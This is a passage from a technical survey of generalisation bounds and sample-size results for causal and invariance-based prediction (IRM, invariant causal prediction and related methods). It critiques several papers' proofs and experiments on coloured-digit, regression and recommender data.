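The running example shows what each term contributes when the learner has unlimited training data and the flip rate rises from 0.1 to 0.9:

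| Features available | Training error | Discrepancy | λ | Bound | Actual test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Colour only | 0.10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The cause gives the lowest error bound, but even that bound is higher than the error rate of guessing. The discrepancy is zero for both the cause and the colour, because each is still a fair coin flip at test. Only λ distinguishes them, and computing λ requires labels from the test distribution. A causal assumption can limit λ without those labels. It implies that the causal rule has the same error at test as in training, which gives an upper limit on λ for any class containing that rule.

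Aaronson and colleagues object that the discrepancy is often too large to be useful. In their photographs, changing one pixel makes the discrepancy maximal for any class with a rule that detects that pixel. Their theorem avoids this by comparing the distributions only on the features that matter. With noisy labels, though, their bound is (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class. For the cause in the running example, this again gives 0.75, plus ε.

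### Comparing causal and associational models

Tople, Sharma and Nori (2019), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, use a bound of this type to argue that causal models generalise better. They mainly study attacks that reveal whether a person's data was in a training set. These attacks are easier when a model does much better on its training examples than on other cases. They call a model causal if it uses only the parents of Y and associational if it may use every feature. They bound the gap between a model's loss on a new distribution P* and its loss on the training sample.

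Their theorem assumes that the distribution of Y given its parents stays the same, that the learner observes all the parents, and that the causal class contains the best predictor based on them. Every input possible under P* must also be possible under the training distribution P. The loss must also obey the triangle inequality. Tople and colleagues list squared loss as an example, but it violates it, since the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2.

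For noisy labels, the bound on the gap adds four terms:

disc(P, P*) + in-distribution bound + loss of h_P on P* + loss of h_P on P

Here h_P is the model in the class with the lowest loss on P. The proof compares the bounds for the two classes term by term. Every causal model is also an associational model that ignores some features, so the causal class can't have a larger discrepancy or VC dimension, and the first two terms of its bound are no larger. But the same is true of any class restricted to a subset of the features, including one that uses only the colour.

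The last two terms do depend on causal structure. The best causal model is the same on P and P*, while the best associational model can change. Tople and colleagues write γ₁ for how much lower the associational model's loss is than the causal model's on P, and γ₂ for how much higher it is on P*. Their bound is lower for the causal class whenever γ₂ is at least γ₁. In the running example, γ₁ is 0.15 and γ₂ is 0.65. With unlimited data, the bound on the gap is 0.5 for the causal class and 1.4 for the associational class, while the actual gaps are 0 and 0.8.

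To show that some P* always makes γ₂ large enough, the proof reverses the relation between Y and the additional features. For absolute loss, it sets both γ₁ and γ₂ equal to the average size of the adjustment that those features make to the prediction. The triangle inequality shows only that neither exceeds this average, so γ₂ could still be smaller than γ₁. The conclusion holds in the running example, but this step of the general proof is unjustified.

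The theorem concerns the gap between two losses, and a model with a smaller gap can still have a larger test error. If the colour's flip rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the causal rule has a gap of 0 and the colour rule a gap of 0.1, but the colour rule still makes fewer mistakes. The gap may be the more relevant quantity for privacy, but someone choosing a predictor needs to know the test error.

### Selecting features from one data set

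These results give causal models an advantage assuming the learner already knows the parents. A single data set may not identify them, however large it is. In the running example, three graphs fit the training data equally well: the true graph C → Y → S, the reversed graph C ← Y ← S, in which the colour is the cause, and a graph in which Y causes both C and S. All three can produce the same joint distribution, so more examples cannot help the learner choose between them.

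Selecting features by accuracy quickly leads to the wrong choice. Nine examples in which C and S disagree are enough to make the colour more accurate on the sample with a probability of about 95%, and a sample of 30 contains nine such examples on average.

A learner can instead aim for the Markov blanket, which it can often find without knowing the causal directions. To check that no other feature adds information about Y, the learner has to compare examples that match on every feature in the candidate set. Ten binary features have 1,024 joint values and twenty have more than a million, so without further assumptions the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the size of the set. Accepting an approximate blanket reduces this number by leaving out features that add little information, but it introduces a bias that depends on how much information those features would have added.

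Even a perfect blanket would not settle the choice between causes and effects, because it contains both.

### The cost of a causal restriction

Restricting a predictor to causes cannot lower the best achievable error on the training distribution, because a learner with more features can still use any rule that depends only on the causes. In the running example, the restriction lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. A smaller class of predictors can still give better results when the sample is small, because it is less able to fit noise.

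Zeng, Li and Cong (2026), in *To Explore The Strange New World Beyond Data Distribution*, claim that causality imposes a "Causality Tax" on language models. They explain in a footnote that causality here means generating text in order, with each token (a word or part of a word) depending on those before it. This has nothing to do with interventions, so the tax is not a penalty for using causal features.

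Zeng and colleagues' argument has two lemmas. In the first, they compare a general family of approximations with a "causal" family inside it, and observe that the best member of the larger family is at least as good as the best member of the smaller one. This is true of any two nested families, and the two best members may be equally good. Tople and colleagues use the same kind of inclusion to reach the opposite conclusion, because they compare the sizes of the classes rather than their best members. A comparison of actual performance has to take into account both the size of each class and how good its best member is.

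The second lemma does not show, as intended, that the causal family has a strictly larger error than the general family. It gives an upper bound of ε on the general family's error and of ε plus a sum of extra terms on the causal family's error, but a looser upper bound does not imply a larger error.

The extra terms are also doubtful. Zeng and colleagues derive them from the condition that each state of an autoregressive model is independent of later states, given the input and the earlier states. Generating text in order does not require this independence. For example, a model can choose its first word at random and then repeat it, so the second word depends entirely on the first. The chain rule of probability can express any joint distribution over a sequence as a product of ordered steps, so ordering alone excludes no distribution.

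Zeng and colleagues' experiments compare an ordinary autoregressive model with two alternatives, one of which is a new design without the sequential chain. The new design has the highest signal-to-noise ratio on all four data sets, by a measure based on the neural tangent kernel, which approximates how a network behaves early in training. Zeng and colleagues state that the tests are not meant to demonstrate practical performance. The tests do not measure the trained models' error on new text or involve choosing between causes and effects as features.

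## PAC bounds when causal features must be found from several environments

A learner cannot tell from a single data set which member of a Markov blanket is the cause, but it sometimes can with data from two environments. The running example now uses the two training environments of Arjovsky and colleagues, where the colour S disagrees with the label Y in 10% and 20% of cases. The cause C disagrees with Y in 25% of cases in both environments, so a learner that compares them can distinguish the colour from the cause without knowing the graph.

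A learner that must find causal features from several environments needs enough examples in each environment to detect a change, and enough environments for every unstable feature to change between at least two of them.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a statistical procedure. They assume that Y depends on some set of features through the same function in every environment, with noise that has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of those features. As before, the parents of Y qualify if no environment intervenes on Y itself, and here no hidden variable may disturb the relation either. The environments may intervene on anything else, and the analyst doesn't have to know where. The procedure has three steps:

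1. For every subset of the features, test at level α whether the relation between Y and that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the features that belong to every subset kept.

With probability at least 1 − α, every feature returned belongs to the true set. This is because the true set passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and if it passes, the intersection of the sets that pass can contain only features from the true set. The guarantee needs no minimum sample size, because a small sample leads to fewer rejections and therefore a smaller intersection, which may be empty.

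In the running example, the intersection is empty however much data the learner has, because Y is a fair coin flip in both environments and so the empty set of features passes the test. If C were instead 1 in 80% of cases in the second environment, Y would be 1 in 65% of cases there, and the empty set would fail. The colour alone and the pair (C, S) would also fail, because the colour's flip rate differs between the environments. Only C would pass, so the procedure would return it.

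With unlimited data, adding environments can only enlarge the set returned, and merging them can only shrink it. Merging does, however, give each test more examples. A test needs more examples when the environments differ less. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 330 examples from each environment to distinguish a flip rate of 10% from one of 20% with 95% probability, and about 24,000 to distinguish 10% from 11%.

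### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets makes sense for a table of measured variables but not for pixels. IRM learns a representation Φ instead, by solving a two-level problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over w and Φ, where w must minimise Rᵉ(·∘Φ) in every training environment e

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, for squared and logistic loss, some w meets the constraint exactly when the expected value of Y given Φ(X) is the same in all environments, wherever their values of Φ(X) overlap.

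IRM therefore requires only a stable expected value, whereas Peters and colleagues require a stable distribution. It also selects the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss instead of intersecting all the invariant sets. In the running example, a constant and the cause C both pass, so the intersection is empty, but IRM selects C. This leaves IRM without protection against environments that are too similar, such as two with the same flip rate.

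A feature can pass the invariance test without causing the label, as with the invariant sets of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. Kamath and colleagues study a two-bit version of the coloured digits in which the label produces both bits, so neither causes it, but IRM keeps the first.

The two-level problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version called IRMv1. Φ outputs a single number, and w is a multiplier fixed at 1. Because the loss is convex in w, the value 1 is optimal exactly when the derivative there is zero. IRMv1 penalises the squared derivative:

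minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ( d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1 )² ]

If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative is the average of Φ(X)(Φ(X) − Y). This is one number per environment, whereas the full condition compares the environments at every value of Φ(X).

### What the penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues give an example where the difference matters. The label, the cause and the colour each take the value −1 or +1. The cause disagrees with the label in 10% of cases. The colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other. The table gives each method's loss and its output when the cause is +1. "Linear IRM" is the version that IRMv1 approximates, with its penalty held at exactly zero.

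| | Colour is +1 | Colour is −1 | Training losses | Loss at a 90% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM relies on the colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. But the cause determines the sign of all three predictors' outputs, so they classify equally well and differ only in confidence.

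A little algebra shows where the extra solution comes from. Let a and b be the two outputs in a row of the table, with opposite outputs when the cause is −1. Each environment imposes one equation on a and b, and that equation is linear in the colour's flip rate. Any two flip rates therefore imply the equations for all the others, and further environments of this kind add nothing. Besides the constant 0 and the causal predictor, the only candidates satisfy

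a + b = 1/(1 − 2α) and a² + b² = 1

where α is the cause's own flip rate. These equations have a solution with a ≠ b only if α is below about 14.6%. At 10% they give the last row of the table. At the running example's 25% they have no solution, so linear IRM finds the cause.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) also traces the trouble to the linear restriction. The full problem links the environments through a shared quantity. The restriction replaces that quantity with an average that varies between environments, which removes the link.

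Finite samples cause a different problem. The frequency of Y = 1 among cases with C = 1 might be 74% in one sample and 76% in another, and a learner that required exact equality would reject the cause. But a small penalty is weak evidence of invariance. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that IRMv1 can miss the invariant predictor when each environment has too little data, even with a penalty close to zero. In the extreme case, when a network fits every training label exactly, Φ(X) − Y is zero on every example, and so is the penalty, whichever features the network uses. The difficulty is not limited to this penalty. Yoav Wald and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in a simple linear setting, rules that fit their training data perfectly cannot be invariant, even though a rule with a less than perfect fit can be.

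### Sample sizes for ERM and IRM

Ahuja and colleagues allow for sampling error by requiring only that the average squared derivative be at most ε. Their class H is a finite set of predictors with losses of at most L and derivatives of at most L′. The learner's target is the expected value of Y given the causal representation, which is worst-case optimal under their assumptions. The parameter ν is the permitted excess over the lowest possible training risk.

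| Shift | Method | Examples that suffice | Approaches the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | (8L²/ν²) log(2\|H\|/δ) | Yes |
| Covariate shift | IRM | the larger of (8L²/ν²) log(4\|H\|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2/δ) | Yes |
| Confounders or effects of Y | ERM | (8L²/ν²) log(2\|H\|/δ) | No |
| Confounders or effects of Y | IRM | (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2\|H\|/δ) | Yes, to within √ε |

The terms with ν come from estimating risks, as in standard PAC bounds, and those with ε come from estimating the penalty. Under covariate shift, the target has the lowest risk, so the sample only has to be large enough for the target to pass the penalty test, and the ε term does not depend on the size of H. When the input contains confounded features or effects of Y, the test must also reject every predictor that is far from the target, so the ε term does depend on the size of H.

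The fourth power of L′ arises because the penalty squares an average. One can estimate this square from products of derivatives on pairs of examples, which can be as large as L′². Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its expected value, uses the square of that bound.

This comparison of the formulas uses a class of 1,000 predictors, with δ, ν and ε all set to 0.05 and a bound of 2 on the loss and its derivative. The bound is realistic because 2 is the maximum of both half the squared error and the absolute value of its derivative when labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1.

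| | L = L′ = 1 | L = L′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, both kinds of shift | 33,910 | 135,637 |
| IRM, covariate shift | 36,128 | 377,742 |
| IRM, confounders or effects of Y | 67,819 | 1,085,096 |

IRM's bound is never smaller than ERM's. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the two methods need similar numbers of samples under covariate shift, and the bounds in the first column are consistent with this. In the second column, IRM's bound is almost three times as large as ERM's, because the conclusion holds only for classes large enough that the first of the two terms in IRM's bound dominates. With confounders or effects, IRM's bound is two or eight times as large as ERM's.

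With enough data, IRM converges to a better predictor than ERM does. With 33,910 examples, ERM's training risk is close to the lowest in the class, but its predictor still uses the colour. For the running example in the two-bit coding, Kamath and colleagues calculate that ERM with unlimited data has a loss of 0.985 at a 90% flip rate. Always predicting 0 has a loss of 0.5, and the IRM predictor has a loss of 0.375.

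The parameters ν and ε measure different things, so equal values do not imply equal accuracy. In the linear theorem, ε bounds the squared distance between the learned and target coefficients, so ε = 0.05 allows a distance of up to about 0.22. Limiting the distance to 0.05 requires ε = 0.0025, which raises the bound from 67,819 examples to about 27 million.

The theorem also assumes that the environments differ in enough ways. For linear models, this requires at least as many environments as features. For polynomial models of degree p with n features, the required number grows as nᵖ, which is about 1,000 for a cubic model with ten features.

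Greater accuracy requires more environments as well as more examples. Let x be the error in the coefficients, Σᵉ the matrix of average products of features in environment e, and cᵉ the average product of the features and the noise in Y. The theorem assumes that, for every x of length √ε or more, the vectors Σᵉx − cᵉ taken together over the environments are large enough in every direction. The target predictor is uncorrelated with the noise in every environment, so cᵉ has no component in the target's direction. Only Σᵉx remains in that direction, and it shrinks with x. If the environments have equal shares of the data and no Σᵉ has an eigenvalue above 1, the assumption requires at least 1/(4ε) environments, which is 5 for ε = 0.05 and 100 for ε = 0.0025. Under this theorem, the learner therefore cannot reach arbitrary accuracy by collecting more examples from a fixed set of environments.

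Ahuja and colleagues have a more general result without these assumptions, but it guarantees only an approximation of the IRM solution for unlimited data. It also replaces ε in the sample-size formula with κ, the smallest gap between ε and the penalty of any predictor in the class. If κ is 0.005, the bound is 7.2 million examples even when L and L′ are both 1.

### Treating interventions as the sample

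Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in the original proof of the linear theorem, which Ahuja and colleagues then corrected. In *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (2022), Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai drop the conditions on how environments differ, but get a weaker guarantee.

They give two examples of why some weakening is unavoidable. In the first, X₁ influences X₃ both directly and through X₂, and the target is the sum of X₂, X₃ and noise. If the two influences on X₃ cancel in every training intervention, X₁ alone appears to have a stable relation to the target. A later intervention that upsets the balance destroys this relation. (The paper names X₂ as the misleading feature, but its equations give X₁.)

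The second example is a chain from X₁ to Xₙ and on to the target. X₁ is always 1, and each later variable up to Xₙ is set to 0 with probability one half and otherwise copies the one before it. Xₙ is 1 only if every later variable copies, which happens on average once in 2ⁿ⁻¹ interventions, or once in 524,288 for n = 20. Until the learner sees this case, X₁ looks like an invariant predictor of a target that stays around zero.

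No reasonable number of interventions can rule out such surprises. But if training and future interventions are independent draws from one distribution, a surprise that is rare in training will also be rare later. Ordinary PAC bounds use the same reasoning, with examples in place of interventions. Parulekar and colleagues call a representation ε-approximately invariant if a single predictor w has a loss gradient of length at most ε in every environment. They can fix w in advance, because changing the representation can make up for any change to w. Each representation then defines a yes-or-no rule for whether the gradient is small under a given intervention.

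The last step is to bound the VC dimension of these rules. For representations that only rescale n features, the squared length of the gradient is a polynomial of degree four in the n scaling factors, so it has on the order of n⁴ terms. The rule compares a weighted sum of these terms with a threshold, and the VC dimension of such rules grows in proportion to the number of terms. The usual PAC bound then gives the number of training interventions. The figures in the last column use δ′ = 0.05, where δ′ is the permitted share of future interventions on which some representation that passed in training fails. They omit constants and a smaller term for the confidence level.

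| Possible interventions | Number needed grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any that leave the equation for Y alone | n⁴/δ′ | 200,000 for 10 features |
| Hard interventions on k fixed variables | k⁴/δ′ | 1,620 for k = 3 |
| Soft interventions on k variables with at most d parents each | d⁴ᵏ/δ′ | 5,120 for k = 2, d = 2 |

The total number of features, n, does not affect the bounds in the last two rows, but the number of examples needed within each intervention still grows roughly as n³. With 10 features, ε = 0.1 and a bound of 1 on the gradient terms, the formula gives about 3.2 million examples for each of the 1,620 data sets. These bounds are very loose. In a simulation with seven variables, Parulekar and colleagues used between 3 and 20 training interventions, and most of the approximately invariant feature sets remained so under most new interventions.

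The guarantee covers typical interventions but not the worst ones. Suppose the colour's flip rate is 10% in 99% of environments and 90% in the rest. A learner with 50 training environments has a 61% chance of never seeing the reversal, in which case the colour looks invariant. A predictor that relies on colour will then fail in 1% of future environments, which a guarantee with δ′ = 0.01 permits. The theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A representation that maps every input to zero meets the invariance condition because its gradient is always zero.

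### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume unlimited data in each environment, so the only limit is the number of environments. In their model, the label determines the averages of two groups of normally distributed features. These averages are the same in every environment for the invariant features but vary between environments for the d environmental features. The learner sees a mixture of both groups. If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if and only if it has more than d training environments, apart from degenerate cases.

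An example with two environmental features, each with a variance of 1, shows why. When the label is +1, their averages are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. When the label is −1, the signs are reversed. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has an average of 3 or −3 in both. The sum therefore passes the invariance test, and its sign gives the right label 98% of the time. An invariant feature with an average of 1 or −1 and the same variance of 1 gives the right label only 84% of the time, so IRM can reduce its training error by using the sum. In a new environment where the averages are −2 and −1 when the label is +1, the sum is right only 2% of the time. If the training data had included a third environment of that kind, the sum would have failed the invariance test.

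With d environmental features, each new environment removes one dimension from the set of misleading combinations. Images can have thousands of such features, but few data sets come from thousands of environments. In 2021, Yining Chen and colleagues, including Rosenfeld and Risteski, responded to this result with a variant of the same model. They proved that ERM and IRM still need a number of environments proportional to d, while an algorithm that repeatedly matches feature distributions across environments needs a number that grows only logarithmically in d. The linear requirement therefore comes partly from IRM rather than from the learning problem.

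According to Parulekar and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues show that two environments almost surely suffice, given unlimited data, if the data distribution depends analytically (very smoothly) on the intervention. This seems to contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues, but the difference can be explained by how many representations the learner may choose from. A given unstable representation passes the test only for exceptional pairs of environments, so with finitely many candidates, a random pair almost surely rules out every unstable one. But two features have infinitely many linear combinations, and for almost any pair of environments, at least one unstable combination passes the test.

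If the mixture is nonlinear, more environments may not help at all. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features inside large balls around the training environments' average environmental features, and uses all the features elsewhere, as ERM would. With 1,000 environmental features of variance 1 and balls of radius 39, fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside the balls. The IRM penalty is therefore tiny, and no realistic sample could distinguish this predictor from the invariant one. In an environment far enough from all the training environments, almost every example falls outside the balls. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the error exceeds 97%.

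The theorem proves that a bad predictor can satisfy the penalised objective almost perfectly, but not that training would find it. To find it, a network would have to learn a sharp change of behaviour in a region where it has almost no data. The theorem still rules out any guarantee for nonlinear models based only on a low value of the objective.

### Enough data but too many subsets

The statistical problem has a better answer for linear regression with measured features. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, divide the features outside the causal set into two kinds. Some, such as the temperature when a cow was photographed, are uncorrelated with the noise in Y, and including them by mistake makes the estimate slightly less precise. Others, such as the colour of the background, help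 to predict the noise, and including them causes a bias that more data cannot remove.

In 2024, Fan and colleagues introduced an estimator that searches for the set to use. It requires any set that includes a feature of the second kind to have different regression coefficients in at least two environments, which is the minimal identification condition according to Gu and colleagues. The estimator then achieves the best possible error rate for ordinary linear regression, so causal coefficients can be learned from several environments at the same rate as associations. With unlimited data, it keeps all the parents of Y and may keep other members of the Markov blanket, but it drops any child of Y that the environments disturb sufficiently. The procedure of Peters and colleagues may instead leave out parents.

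Both methods have to search through subsets of features, of which there are about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. The search adds little to the number of examples needed, but it can make the computation impossible. Gu and colleagues prove that this computational difficulty is inherent in the problem, whatever algorithm is used. They consider a simplified version with two environments, where all the covariances are known exactly and so there is no sampling error. The task is to decide whether some non-empty set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments.

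The learner can check a proposed set by solving just two regressions. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. The proof translates 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions, into a pair of environments. The translation preserves the number of solutions. Deciding whether a set exists remains NP-hard even when the identification condition holds.

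Finding the right features is also a hard search problem in sparse regression, but a convex penalty on the size of the coefficients gives good predictions without solving that problem. Gu and colleagues show that invariance has no equally general shortcut. Unless all such search problems have fast algorithms, no fast method can achieve even a reasonable prediction error in the worst case.

Hard cases need not be typical ones, and the same paper proposes a method that is fast under additional conditions. It minimises the pooled squared error plus

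γ Σⱼ wₖ(j) |βⱼ|

where βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j, and the weight wₖ(j) is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when the model includes that feature. A larger k allows more computation in finding the weights. If the features have a suitable low-dimensional structure, a small k is enough to recover the causal coefficients. If k equals the number of features, the method needs no more assumptions than that of Fan and colleagues, but it loses its speed. When it does identify the causal coefficients, raising γ from zero moves the solution gradually from pooled least squares to the causal predictor. A user who expects only moderate shifts can stop in between.

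### Other kinds of invariance

All these methods look for features that give Y the same distribution, or at least the same expected value, in every environment. That is the wrong test if the frequency of Y changes between environments. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, in every hospital. If half of a hospital's patients are ill, 90% of those with the symptom have the disease, but if a tenth are ill, only 50% do. IRM would reject the symptom, although the disease causes it in the same way everywhere. Peters and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no environment intervenes on Y.

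Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, reverse the condition for problems of this type by looking for a representation whose distribution, given the label, is the same in every environment. The symptom meets this condition, but a learner that uses it still has to adjust its predictions to the new frequency of the disease.

Choosing between the two conditions normally requires knowing the causal direction. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer it from the data. Their objective is the highest training loss in any environment plus a penalty based on three candidate conditions: the distribution of the label given the representation is the same across environments, the distribution of the representation given the label is the same across environments, or the representation is independent of the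 environment. CaSN used the third condition for one of its graphs.

The penalty gives most weight to whichever condition the representation violates least. Behnam and Wang argue that only the condition that matches the true graph is compatible with good prediction, so the weights should settle on it. They prove that, with n examples, the method picks the right condition with probability at least

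1 − 6 exp(−nη²/(8192κ⁴)) − δ′

Here κ is a constant of the method (unrelated to the κ of Ahuja and colleagues), η measures how clearly the data separate the right condition from the wrong ones, and δ′ allows for an approximation in the computation. If κ is 1 and η is 0.1, the exponential term falls below 5% at about 3.9 million examples. In Behnam and Wang's simulations, 5,000 examples were enough for an accuracy of at least 95%.

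In the running example, the cause C satisfies all three conditions, so there is no gap between them and the guarantee does not apply. The colour violates the first two conditions but, as with CaSN, satisfies the third. Once the penalty concentrates on the least violated condition, it is zero for both features, and only the training loss separates them. In the worse of the two training environments, the colour is wrong in 20% of cases and the cause in 25%, so the colour has the better objective value.

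## Controlled experiments on constructed shifts

PAC bounds for causal prediction state how many examples are enough, often millions, but a learner may need far fewer. Experimenters can measure how many it needs on data they construct, because they know which features are causes and can set the size of the shift.

### Four versions of the coloured digits

Ahuja and colleagues came closest to a direct test of a sample-complexity claim. They trained ERM and IRM on between 1,000 and 60,000 coloured digits from two environments and measured the error in a third. Their four data sets differ in how the colour comes to be related to the label:

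- In the anticausal set, which is the original design of Arjovsky and colleagues, the colour copies the noisy label. The copy is wrong in 10% and 20% of cases in training and in 90% at test.
- In the confounded set, the colour copies the noise instead of the label, with the same three error rates. Green usually means that the noise reversed the label in training, and usually means that it didn't at test.
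- In the hybrid set, each image follows the anticausal design with probability 0.8 and the confounded design otherwise.
- In the covariate-shift set, every label is correct and the colours are random, but the selection of images favours those whose colour matches the label in training and those whose colour doesn't at test. The digit alone still determines the label, so P(Y|X) stays the same.

The table gives the average test error over ten trials, in per cent. A rule that identified every digit correctly and ignored the colour would have a test error of 0% on the covariate-shift set and 25% on the others.

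| Examples | Covariate shift, ERM / IRM | Anticausal, ERM / IRM | Confounded, ERM / IRM | Hybrid, ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3 / 42.8 | 78.0 / 77.1 | 65.2 / 65.6 | 65.4 / 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 23.9 / 28.9 | 75.2 / 74.9 | 67.9 / 67.6 | 62.9 / 61.1 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 / 14.8 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 62.1 / 51.5 |
| 30,000 | 9.9 / 11.2 | 69.9 / 49.6 | 67.3 / 47.0 | 60.5 / 35.0 |
| 60,000 | 8.2 / 9.6 | 72.0 / 32.8 | 67.6 / 44.9 | 59.7 / 32.8 |

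Under covariate shift, Ahuja and colleagues' theorem predicts that IRM and ERM need similar sample sizes. The results mostly agree, with IRM clearly ahead only at 1,000 examples. More data removes most of the error caused by the shift even without an invariance penalty, because the rule that ignores colour is also the best one on the training distribution.

On the other three sets, ERM's error stays near or above 60% at every sample size, in line with the theorem that more data cannot remove its bias. IRM needs more data here to find the causal feature. It does no better than ERM with 1,000 or 5,000 examples, but it does better with 10,000, and its advantage is still growing at 60,000.

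Training probably requires thousands of images because of overfitting. The IRM penalty vanishes when a network fits every training label, and small samples are easier to fit. The requirement can't come from the need to detect that the colour's error rate differs between the environments, since that takes only a few hundred images from each.

IRM does worst on the confounded set, although statistically this set poses the same problem as the anticausal one. Swapping red and green on every digit of one class turns the confounded set into the anticausal set, so every rule based on digit class and colour has a counterpart in the other set with exactly the same error in all three environments. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that correlations due to confounders may need more samples to overcome, but the 12-point gap at 60,000 examples must come from how networks learn. In the confounded set, colour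 alone has almost no mutual information with the label, so a network can exploit it only by combining it with the digit.

The theorem for confounders and effects doesn't cover the small neural network and two environments used in the experiment, so the experiment supports the theorem's direction but doesn't test its numbers. ERM and IRM also received different amounts of training. ERM made 100 passes through the data, while IRM took 1,000 steps of 512 images each, which is fewer than nine passes through 60,000 images but more than 500 passes through 1,000 images.

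To test whether causal features need fewer samples, one would also have to train a network on greyscale images at each sample size and compare its accuracy on fresh images from the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues made a similar comparison at one sample size. Their greyscale network reached 73.0% test accuracy, against 66.9% for IRM on coloured images. Knowing in advance which feature to ignore therefore raised accuracy under the shift by about six percentage points.

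### The same comparison in linear regression

Ahuja and colleagues repeated the comparison with linear models of ten features and two training environments. They measured the squared distance between the estimated and causal coefficients, averaged over 25 trials.

| Examples | Covariate shift, ERM / IRM | Anticausal, ERM / IRM | Confounded, ERM / IRM | Hybrid, ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.65 / 0.57 | 1.57 / 0.82 | 1.48 / 0.59 | 1.81 / 1.13 |
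| 200 | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.63 | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.87 / 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 / 0.051 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.76 / 0.61 |
| 2,000 | 0.018 / 0.035 | 0.77 / 0.54 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.74 / 0.58 |

These data come closer to the linear theorem, under which the number of examples must grow as 1/ε² to bring the squared distance below ε. If IRM followed this rate, its squared distance would shrink by a factor of about 6 between 50 and 2,000 examples. In the anticausal case it shrinks by a factor of 1.5 and then stops improving. The theorem requires at least ten environments here, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does show that extra examples didn't make up for the missing environments. Ahuja and colleagues also chose the penalty weight by validation on the training environments, where relying on effects improves the validation score.

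Under covariate shift, neither ERM nor IRM performs clearly better in the experiments. With larger samples, however, ERM is ahead by more than chance would explain, and IRM needs 2,000 examples to get as close as ERM does with 1,000.

With 50 examples in the confounded column, IRM's squared distance is less than half of ERM's, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. The advantage is gone at 2,000 examples, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to ERM's very small bias in this setting. IRM's lead at 50 examples may also have little to do with invariance. Ahuja and colleagues solved ERM exactly but trained IRM by gradient descent, which can leave coefficients closer to their starting values and so reduce the effect of noise in small samples. IRM is also slightly ahead with 50 and 200 examples under covariate shift, where there is no spurious relation to remove.

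### Testing whether CaRR finds the parents

Yang and colleagues tested CaRR on synthetic data with five parents of the label, five non-descendants and five descendants. The input lists all fifteen variables, so a method only has to select columns, not unmix them. Each setting has 500 points. They scored the learned representation by its distance correlation with each group of variables. Distance correlation measures dependence and is zero only if the two are independent.

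CaRR's representation had a higher distance correlation with the parents than the base model's (the same network trained only to predict the label), and it varied less between runs. Its correlation with the other two groups was "slightly lower" than with the parents.

This score can't show that a representation has left out the effects. In the running example, the colour S has a distance correlation of 0.4 with the cause C, while a noisy copy of S that is wrong 20% of the time has a correlation of 0.24. Removing the noise would raise the score, even though the representation contains only the effect. A better test would vary the descendants while holding the parents fixed, and check whether the representation changes.

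They ran a similar test on 202,599 celebrity photographs with hand-labelled attributes, where the task was to predict smiling. They assumed a causal graph in which youth and sex are parents of smiling and an open mouth is its effect. CaRR was again closer to the assumed parents than the base model was.

The 2022 paper's synthetic experiments vary β, the noise variance in its sample-size theorem, but they measure distance correlation instead of the error in estimated information. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports results for different sample sizes, so the experiments do not test the sample-size claim.

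### The recommender data

Yang and colleagues also used three sets of ratings: Yahoo! R3 for songs, PCIC for films and Coat for clothing. Training uses ratings of items users chose themselves, and the shifted test uses ratings of items shown at random. The table gives percentage accuracy for standard training, without adversarial noise. The fourth column is CaRR without its counterfactual term.

| Test data | Base model | Ordinary bottleneck | Without counterfactual term | CaRR |
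|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3, shifted | 61.0 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
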